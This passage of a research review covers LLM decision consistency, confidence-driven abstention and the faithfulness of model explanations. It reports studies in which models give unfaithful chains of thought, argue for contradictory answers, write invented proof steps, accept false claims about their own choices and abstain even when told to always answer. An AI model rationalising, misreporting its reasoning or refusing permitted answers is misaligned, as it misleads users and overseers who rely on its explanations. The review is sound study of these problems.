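The share of requests whose label changes at all depends heavily on the number of runs, since even a label with a 5% chance per response will usually appear at least once in 20 responses. The last column is a better measure of serious inconsistency.

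Some of the changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. With three labels (compliance, partial compliance and refusal), the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

Between 5% and 12% of requests also changed label across five runs at temperature zero. Rounding differences probably account for some of these changes, but the judge was inconsistent too. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them (5.8%). If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it alone would produce about 51 of the model's 81 label changes. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such requests, so most of that model's label changes probably come from real differences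 in its responses.

The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. For 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed. The figure was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. These categories are rough, because Larsen assigned them by searching for keywords. Some of the instability on copyright requests may also come from the labels, because a response that paraphrases a protected text or reproduces a few lines of it is hard to label.

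Larsen also reports that the models' decisions were less stable on requests they complied with more often, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models refused most requests, and when refusal is the most common label, any compliance automatically lowers the measured stability.

Responses vary mainly on ambiguous requests, which fits the general pattern that close decisions flip most easily. This limits what one response can reveal about a model's character. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label for the same request 92.5% of the time, or 90.3% at temperature 1, but most of these cases were clear. For copyright requests, the most common label accounted for only 57% of responses on average, so one response is little better than a guess at what the model usually does.

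Suppose one model complies with a borderline request 5% of the time and another 50% of the time. A single refusal is only 1.9 times as likely from the first model as from the second, while ten refusals in ten independent runs are about 600 times as likely. A user who sees one refusal therefore has little evidence that the model is cautious, although that conclusion would usually be right for a clearly harmful request.

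## Whether models act on their own confidence

Models decline some questions because they are unsure of the answer, rather than because the request is harmful. Users would want a model to do this when its confidence is low, but a model can contain a confidence signal without using it. For example, the classifier from *Semantic Entropy Probes* predicted from a model's internal state whether the model's answers would vary in meaning. This shows that an observer can extract the information, but not that it affects what the model does.

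Evidence that a model uses its confidence has to come from its decisions. Such a model should abstain more often when its confidence is low, even among equally difficult questions, and its decisions should change when researchers directly alter its confidence.

### An experiment in four phases

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for both kinds of evidence. They converted factual questions from SimpleQA to four-option multiple choice and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

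1. **Answer.** Each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the output probability of its choice, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then showed the model its answer and asked for its verbal confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. **Answer or abstain.** The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
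3. **Steering.** The researchers pushed Gemma's internal activations towards high or low confidence while it decided whether to answer.
4. **Stated threshold.** The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100.

Both confidence measures come from the first phase, when the models could not yet abstain. The table shows results from the second phase. Accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

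| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions declined | Accuracy on questions answered | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia.

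Confidence was the best predictor tested, but not a very good one. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.11. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions and gained just 5 points of accuracy on the rest. If confidence is normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, a strict cut-off that declined the same number of questions would have raised accuracy to about 82%. The 77% threshold in the table is also uncertain, because the coefficients from a regression with confidence as the only predictor imply a threshold of 56%.

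### Changing the confidence

The researchers averaged Gemma's internal activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. On 500 other questions, they added this difference to the model's activity to steer it towards high confidence, or subtracted it to steer it towards low confidence. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering, compared with 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

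Steering could work by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each route. They attributed 67.1% of the total effect to changes in confidence, 26.2% to changes in the rule, and 39% to a direct effect through neither route. These shares sum to more than 100% because effects in a logistic model don't add up exactly.

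The mediation result is also partly circular. The researchers defined high confidence in this phase as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, and they measured changes in confidence by changes in that gap. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was the most probable. A push that only made the abstain option less likely would therefore produce much the same result, even if it had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

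A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids this problem. It derives the steering direction from activity recorded before the model had seen any option to abstain, and uses only the part specific to verbal confidence and unrelated to output probability. Pushing Gemma 4 31B towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model rarely abstained anyway. This is better evidence that something linked to confidence influences the decision to abstain, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

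### Policy temperature

Kumaran and colleagues describe the decision to abstain with a logistic function:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}$$

$C$ is the model's confidence, $T$ is the threshold, and $\tau$ is the policy temperature, which is one divided by the size of the slope. When the policy temperature is near zero, the model always answers if its confidence is above the threshold and always abstains if it is below. A higher temperature makes the transition more gradual. With a threshold of 0.5 and a policy temperature of 0.1, a model with confidence 0.6 still abstains 27% of the time.

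| Confidence (threshold 0.5) | Abstains, $\tau$ = 0.1 | Abstains, $\tau$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 12% |

In the second phase, the four models had policy temperatures between 0.18 and 0.22, close to the last column.

Policy temperature comes from a curve fitted across many different questions, so it does not measure how much a model's decisions vary when the same question is repeated. Decoding temperature affects that variation, and the two are easy to confuse because the formula for policy temperature looks like the softmax. All the models except DeepSeek, which sampled at a temperature of 0.7, used greedy decoding, so they would have made nearly the same decisions in a second run. The 27% in the example means that a model declines about 27 of 100 different questions on which its confidence is 0.6, and it would decline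 mostly the same 27 each time.

A model's policy temperature also rises when researchers measure its confidence badly, so it doesn't necessarily measure noise in the model's rule. Suppose a model applies a strict threshold of 0.5 to its real confidence, but the researchers' estimate of that confidence is typically off by 0.17. When the estimate is 0.6, the real confidence would be below the threshold about 28% of the time. The model would then appear to have a policy temperature of 0.1, even though its rule has no noise.

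Gemma's internal state contained information relevant to its decisions to abstain that output probability and verbal confidence did not capture, which probably explains some of the measured noise. A classifier using the internal state from just before Gemma answered could predict its later abstentions with a discrimination of 77%, even after the researchers accounted for both measures.

### Following a stated threshold

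In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but none followed it exactly. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. The table shows where the switch occurs on the fitted curves. Policy temperature here measures how gradually a model switches as the stated threshold rises, so the values aren't directly comparable with those from the second phase.

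| Model | Threshold at which it abstains half the time, at 80% confidence | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 0.39 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 0.29 |

GPT-4o was especially cautious. A stated threshold of zero amounts to an instruction to always answer, but according to the fitted curve, GPT-4o would still abstain 56% of the time at a confidence of 50%. GPT-4o's confidence mattered about as much as the threshold. For Gemma, adding confidence to the threshold raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.34 to 0.37.

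Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The results therefore describe how models use confidence when a prompt gets them to abstain, and many models may seldom abstain by default.

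### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

Verbal confidence was much worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted abstention about equally well. The table compares the two measures, using pseudo-R² for the fit to abstention in the second phase, with control variables such as question difficulty included.

| Model | Discrimination: output probability | Discrimination: verbal confidence | Fit to abstention: output probability | Fit to abstention: verbal confidence |
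|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 53% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 56% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 80B | 70% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In all four models, verbal confidence and output probability together predicted abstention better than either did alone. Verbal confidence therefore contains information about the decision to abstain that output probability lacks, although little of that information is about whether the answer is right.

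Kumaran studied this difference in eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later request, it saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it or replace it with "I don't know". On average, verbal confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with discrimination 16 percentage points higher. Output probability predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

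In Gemma 4, a classifier could predict whether the model would commit from its internal state right after an answer, before the model had seen the request to decide. The classifier's discrimination was 94% for this decision but only 66% for whether the answer was correct. Before the model had answered, discrimination was 68% for the decision and 53% for correctness.

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of correctness. He acknowledges that the 16-point gap alone doesn't establish this, since a graded signal that controls a yes-or-no decision will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness. To rule out this explanation, he removed the part of verbal confidence that output probability could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with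 a median discrimination of 64%, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

A mistaken estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model estimates 80% for one and 40% for the other. If it uses these estimates both to state its confidence and to decide, it will commit to the first answer and withdraw the second. The errors in its estimates then predict its decisions but not whether the answers are right. This explanation doesn't fit every result, because in some tests the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

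Under either interpretation, a statement such as "I am 90% sure" may predict whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

### When mistakes become more costly

A model that uses its confidence well should also abstain more when errors are expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a simple scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence $c$ satisfies

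$$c \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The researchers told ten models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and let them decide whether to answer. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On HLE, a set of very difficult expert questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more. Its decisions matched the rule above only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

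Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. This improved all ten models' scores on HLE at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. They take this as evidence that the models state useful confidence but fail to act on it. However, a system that declined every question would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored with the rule, so the improvement may come mostly from answering fewer questions.

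The two experiments test different abilities, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues. Confidence can influence which questions a model declines even if the model doesn't change how many it declines when the stakes change. The prompts also differed, in that Kumaran and colleagues urged caution or stated a threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. Gemma didn't adjust to the first threshold prompt, which suggests that even stating a threshold isn't always enough.

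### Memory against a false document

Confidence could also influence whom a model believes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document containing a plausible but false answer. Half of the questions were about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. The models included versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without built-in reasoning. They reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave a final answer.

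On obscure questions, the model was more likely to follow the false document when its confidence was lower. The odds of following it fell by about 38% with each additional point of confidence, so a model that followed the document half the time at confidence 3 would follow it 38% of the time at confidence 4. Among these questions, the subject's fame did not predict whether the model followed the document. Confidence was slightly higher when the model had answered the question correctly before seeing the document, with a correlation of 0.13.

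Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception: across all conditions, the correlation between confidence and following the document was close to zero in both versions of Claude, compared with −0.16 to −0.23 in the other six models. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the framing of the instructions. When the prompt told Claude to rely on its own knowledge, it often followed the document anyway and stated high confidence. Claude ran at a decoding temperature of 1 and most of the others at 0, but this is unlikely to explain the difference because GPT-4o showed the same relationship at both settings.

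Another of the paper's figures makes the exception less clear. On obscure questions in the two conditions where memory and the document competed, including the one that Jeripity Venkata blames, Claude's correlation was −0.59, compared with −0.73 for GPT-4o. The near-zero figure also includes famous questions and a condition in which the prompt told the models to answer only from the document. They nearly always did so, and their ratings reflected confidence in the document. Pooling these cases may therefore have hidden a relationship that Claude also shows.

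The written reasoning revealed even less about the decision than the ratings did. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in another. After phrases about the source of information were removed, the two reasoning texts were almost as similar (0.78) as texts that led to the same answer (0.82), while texts about unrelated questions scored 0.14. For example, Claude was asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both times it wrote that he was an astronomer, had discovered a comet and taught guitar, and it rated its confidence at 4, but it accepted the document's claim only once.

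This experiment can't show that confidence caused the decisions. The models gave their ratings after reasoning, when they may already have settled on an answer, so the rating could reflect the decision instead of influencing it. The main analysis also left out responses that matched neither the correct answer nor the false one, which made up 22% to 51% of responses to obscure questions, depending on the model. Many of these were hedges, which are one way to act on low confidence.

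### Free answers, newer models and longer tasks

The clearest causal evidence comes from two Gemma models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Kumaran found that verbal confidence also predicted later commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, including free-form answers to HLE questions. But he did not steer the reasoning models. Output probability is a poor standard of comparison for these models, because much of their uncertainty is spread over the reasoning. In four of seven tests, output probability separated right answers from wrong ones less well than verbal confidence did.

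The models are also fairly old or small. Three of the four studies use GPT-4o, and although some newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash are included, no study tests the flagship models released in 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the steering experiments on closed models because steering requires access to internal activations.

A model that works through many steps has to decide when to check a result, abandon an approach or ask the user before it does something irreversible. None of these experiments addresses whether confidence influences such decisions, and Kumaran and colleagues leave the question open. Timing could matter a great deal, because a random choice early on can settle the answer, and a model that checked its confidence only before the final step might then have no reason to stop.

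## Whether explanations are less reliable when the model is uncertain

A model that is almost evenly split between granting and refusing a loan can still write a fluent explanation for either outcome. Someone who reads only the explanation can't tell how close the decision was. Whether people should trust explanations of uncertain decisions less depends on what the explanations are for.

An explanation is stable if computing it again gives the same result, faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and predictive if it helps someone work out how the model would decide a slightly different case. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. If a bank told every rejected applicant that their income was too low, its explanations would be stable. But they would be unfaithful whenever the model had relied on something else, and they might not be predictive, because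 the model might reject the same applicant again after a pay rise.

### Explanations that change when recomputed

Models that score loan applications or medical records don't provide explanations for their scores, so users often run a separate program to produce them. SHAP, a widely used one, assigns each feature of a case, such as age or income, the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. To leave a feature out of a combination, SHAP replaces its value with values from a sample of other people's records.

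The background records are usually chosen at random, so two runs of SHAP can credit features differently for the same prediction by the same model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation on four datasets and five types of model, running SHAP five times per case with 100 background records each time. In their example, a model confidently refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. One run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features. Another ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. The two lists share no features, so Alice can't tell what to change before she applies again.

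The problem was much worse on some datasets than others. On Give Me Some Credit, a collection of 45,000 borrowers' records, two runs for the same neural network ranked different features as most important 43% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the top feature for the same type of network stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs. The amount of credit assigned to each feature changed little, so the explanations would have looked stable if only those amounts had been compared.

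The researchers compared explanations of confident predictions, which had a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, with explanations of uncertain ones, which had a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more. But the rankings for confident predictions sometimes differed as much as rankings that the researchers had deliberately perturbed to set a benchmark. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several types of model.

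The likely reason is that confident predictions can have several features with small and nearly equal credits. An error of 0.002 can reorder the top three credits if they are 0.012, 0.011 and 0.010, but not if they are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. Hwang and colleagues consider their data consistent with this, but they didn't measure the gaps between credits within individual cases.

Confident predictions might have small SHAP credits because the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output on the background records. Suppose the average output is a 7% chance of serious payment trouble. The credits for a borrower at 2% add up to −5 points, while those for a borrower at 50% add up to +43 points. The model is more confident about the first borrower, but that borrower's credits are smaller unless large positive and negative credits cancel out. This would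 fit the reversal on Give Me Some Credit if most of the confident predictions on that dataset were of no trouble.

A user can make SHAP more stable by replacing the random sample with a compact summary of the records. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit the top three features then often differed from those obtained using all the training records. The difference exceeded the benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The results aren't simply errors, because the summary changes the quantity SHAP estimates, but a stable explanation may not be the one the user wanted.

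### Explanations that look right to people

Some researchers judge explanations by plausibility, or how well the explanations match the reasons people would give. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, tested five small language models that classified sentiment or detected hate speech in texts. They used methods that score each word by how strongly the model's output responds to it, and compared the highest-scoring words with those human annotators had marked as important. To make the models less certain, they added typos, replaced words with synonyms or masked words.

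More noise usually raised uncertainty and made explanations less plausible, meaning that they matched human judgement less well. Across individual texts that a model classified correctly, however, high uncertainty didn't reliably go with implausible explanations. For models whose training included noisy text, the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility could even be moderately positive. Discarding every explanation of an uncertain prediction would therefore remove some of the most plausible ones. Plausibility is a weak standard, though, because a model may not rely on the words that people find important.

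Marjanović and colleagues also suggest using the stability of an explanation as a warning that the model may be unreliable. When they replaced letters with similar-looking digits, the accuracy of one model, BERT, fell steeply while its measured uncertainty hardly rose. In such cases, an explanation that changes a lot after a small edit to the text could reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the model's confidence.

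### What the final answer depends on

Language models can write their own explanations, and people often read a chain of thought as one. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps its chain of thought gives in support.

1. Another language model reads the chain of thought. For each step, and for the answer, it finds a minimal set of earlier steps from which that part follows.
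2. The researchers compare the original model's predictions of each part in three contexts: the question alone, the question with the supporting steps, and the question with all the earlier text.
3. They call the change from adding the supporting steps $D_2$, and the further change from adding everything else $D_1$.

The unfaithfulness of the answer is then

$$\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}$$

Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model gives one of them a probability of 20% from the question alone, 80% with the supporting steps and 95% with the whole text. On average over the two answers, $D_2$ is 1.25 nats and $D_1$ is 0.09 nats, so unfaithfulness is 7%. The score for a whole chain uses the same formula, with $D_1$ and $D_2$ summed over all the steps and the answer.

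To check the scores, Liu and colleagues gave models help and told them not to mention it. When the help was a confirmation, in the prompt, of the model's earlier answer, the unfaithfulness score for the answer rose, for example from 2.9% to 6.2% on one set of maths problems, but the score for the whole chain did not. When the help was an outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole chain rose by about 1 point on maths problems and 7 points on questions that require combining several facts.

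They then compared both scores with the entropy of the answer. The table shows the rank correlations for the largest model, Qwen3-30B.

| Dataset | Entropy and unfaithfulness of the answer | Entropy and $D_1$ of the answer | Entropy and unfaithfulness of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

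For all five models, answers with higher entropy tended to be more unfaithful, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The unfaithfulness of the whole chain was not clearly linked to the answer's entropy. The link between a single step's unfaithfulness and its own entropy weakened for steps farther from the answer and sometimes reversed.

The link may be strong at the answer partly because close decisions are easier to change. Suppose a step that the answer doesn't logically need adds 1 to the score of option A. If the options were level, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, and $D_1$ is 0.11 nats. If A was already at 98%, it rises to 99.3%, and $D_1$ is 0.005 nats. The same influence therefore gives a $D_1$ about 21 times as large in the close decision. This reflects a real effect, not just the formula, because an irrelevant remark is more likely to change the answer when the options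 are close.

Wording may also explain part of the link. Entropy here is averaged over the answer's tokens, so it reflects how many ways the model could phrase the answer as well as its doubt. Earlier steps can influence the phrasing without affecting the conclusion, which would raise $D_1$ for answers that leave more room for phrasing. If entropy mainly reflected doubt, less faithful answers should also be wrong more often. In Qwen3-30B, this was true on the multi-fact questions, but on both sets of maths problems wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones.

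Without secret help, Qwen3-30B's average answer unfaithfulness was low, between 3% and 5.5%, so its answers depended almost entirely on the steps that supported them. The correlations show that uncertain answers are less faithful than certain ones by this measure, but not that uncertain answers are often unfaithful.

### When the answer is settled before the reasoning

High confidence can make a chain of thought unfaithful in another way. Boppana and colleagues found that on some easy questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal state predicted the final answer before the reasoning began. Even sensible-looking reasoning may have no effect on an answer that is already settled.

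The unfaithfulness score isn't designed to detect when an answer barely depends on the chain of steps. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 99% from the question alone, the steps can hardly change it, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both close to zero. Their ratio can still be low, which makes the chain look faithful.

It therefore matters when confidence is measured. High confidence before the reasoning suggests that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, while confidence that becomes high only afterwards may mean that the reasoning led the model to its answer. The final probability alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is close to 100% in both.

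Getting the same answer in every complete run doesn't show whether the model needed its written reasoning. A model might get 391 for 17 × 23 every time it writes out the working, giving the answer zero entropy across runs, yet fail without the working. A better check is to make the model answer before it reasons. If it gives the same answer with the same confidence, the written steps probably explain little about how it got there, though they may still be a correct argument for the answer.

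### Reasons for choices made by chance

A more basic problem with explanations that a model writes after choosing is that a random draw may have determined the choice. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with a guessing game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He later asked which option it had chosen.

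The answers were spread over the ten options. Every run had exactly the same text up to that question, and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not have made a secret choice beforehand, and the choice was made only when the answer was randomly drawn. When the prompt instead told the model that its secret choice was option 8, the model gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%, so the models could keep a secret choice when there was one.

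Shkolnikov then sampled an option and added it to the conversation. After that, the models reported that option in about 99% of cases. Their explanations also matched it, though he gives no separate figure for them. In a control, the prompt stated both the choice and a reason for it (the option had an even number), and the models repeated that reason.

Suppose one run of the experiment samples 3 and another samples 7, though the model computed the same scores in both. Facts about the model could explain why 7 was likely, but not why it chose 7 instead of 3 in that run, because that also depended on the random number used for sampling.

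Similarly, if a model leans 60/40 towards refusing a loan and samples at temperature 1, two runs reach opposite decisions almost half the time, and each may come with a confident explanation. This rarely happens with a 98/2 decision, where the reasons favouring the leading option account for nearly all of the outcome. Explanations given after the choice are therefore less complete when the decision is close, even if every reason they mention is genuine. If the model reasons first and then follows its reasoning, the explanation precedes the choice, but chance may still have determined which line of reasoning it took.

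Sampling can also produce an answer that the model scored lower than the alternative. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The decoder's settings usually made the false answer impossible, but they left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher. He didn't ask for explanations here, but if they followed the answer as they did in the game, the model would sometimes justify an answer it had scored lower than the true one.

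### When someone swaps the choice

People also justify choices they didn't make, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this in people and language models. Fifty participants read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On four of their 20 trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, close to the 87% in the original 2005 experiment, in which people chose between faces.

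One participant preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Some drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, so those participants may have remembered it without noticing the swap.

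Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models. After a model had chosen, say, response B and given its reasons, the next message thanked it for preferring A and asked why A was better. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases and argued for the response they had rejected. The models could reread their earlier replies, which people in the experiment couldn't do.

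When the reasons were removed from the first reply, leaving only the chosen letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. The increase was significant in only four of the 15 models, although the abstract presents it as the general result. Six models caught nearly all the false claims with or without their earlier reasons.

According to Wu, models are more easily misled when their preference is "weak", meaning that their choice disagreed with a human annotator's label. This doesn't measure whether the model was unsure, so the result doesn't show that explanations of uncertain choices are especially untrustworthy. When the model and the annotator disagreed, the false claim pointed to the response that the annotator had preferred. The model may have accepted the claim because, on a second look, that response was better. Testing the effect of uncertainty would require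 each model's probability for its first choice, or several samples of that choice.

### Arguments for contradictory answers

Models can give explanations for incompatible answers even when no one misleads them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models pairs of questions in separate conversations, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. They used 4,834 pairs and sampled ten chains of thought for each question.

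Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly argued that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. A reader of the second argument couldn't tell that the model would often have answered yes.

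The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model got one right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, and the gap matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. The researchers suggest that a model leans towards yes or no first and then produces an argument to justify it. They support this with signs of the leaning that they found in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

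Some of these pairs could arise by chance when a model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about a topic and answers yes 60% of the time to every question. With 20 answers per pair, about 13% of pairs will have at least 15 yes answers, which is enough to count as unfaithful. With 200 answers per pair, a share of yes answers that high would almost never occur. Arcuschin and colleagues reran the flagged pairs with many more samples for the eight models with the lowest rates, and 76% still met the criteria. Most of the contradictions in those models are therefore systematic, but about a quarter may be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest rate, wasn't included in this check, although its rate hardly changed when they varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.

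Alternatively, the reasoning may be faithful but start from unreliable memories. A model that is unsure when a film came out may recall different dates when the question is worded differently, and then reason correctly from each. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved changed facts without a change of argument. The researchers reply that the changes consistently favoured the same answer, which independent memory errors would not do. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but a different argument, so faulty recall can't be the cause.

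With a small reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once in ten attempts, for lack of information. With the largest budget, it declined much less often and sometimes invented grounds for an answer instead. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs with the large budget included a question that the model had declined at least once with the small one. A random selection of pairs would include such a question at most 54% of the time, since each pair contains two questions. Unfaithful explanations therefore seem to be concentrated where the model lacks information, although this evidence comes from a small number of pairs in one model.

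Written proofs can conceal uncertainty in a similar way. Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asked for which powers $n$ the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one combination of values for $n=2$, which failed, then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every power above 1. The final answer, $n=1$, was right, but the text contained no such examination, so a reader who trusted the explanation would think the model had proved an answer it had guessed.

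### Predicting how the model decides a changed case

All this might suggest that self-explanations are worthless, but they do contain information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether reading an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next decision. A model might judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The observer, another language model, then has to predict what the first model will decide about a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. The gain from the explanation is

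$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% recovers 10 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 33%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

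Some explanations misled observers. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

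The test is stricter for uncertain decisions because Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per case. If a model samples its answers and splits 60/40 on the changed case, even an observer who knows exactly how it decides can be right only 60% of the time. If half of the changed cases are that close and the other half split 98/2, the best possible accuracy is 79%. If observers reach 70% without an explanation, a perfect explanation would have a gain of only 30%, because the formula counts errors caused by the model's random variation as missing information.

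Chance could also make a good explanation look misleading. If an explanation correctly leads all five observers to the more likely answer in a 60/40 case, they will all be wrong 40% of the time. GPT-5.2's switch might be such a case, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes a shared bias more plausible. Researchers could distinguish chance from bias by asking the model about each changed case 20 times and having observers predict the share of each answer. In the 60/40 case, an explanation that led observers to expect that split would then count as a success.

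## Using confidence to decide when and how to explain a decision

If a model's explanations are worse when its confidence is low, a system could use a confidence gate, a rule that shows explanations only when confidence is high.

1. The model makes a decision.
2. The system estimates the model's confidence in that decision.
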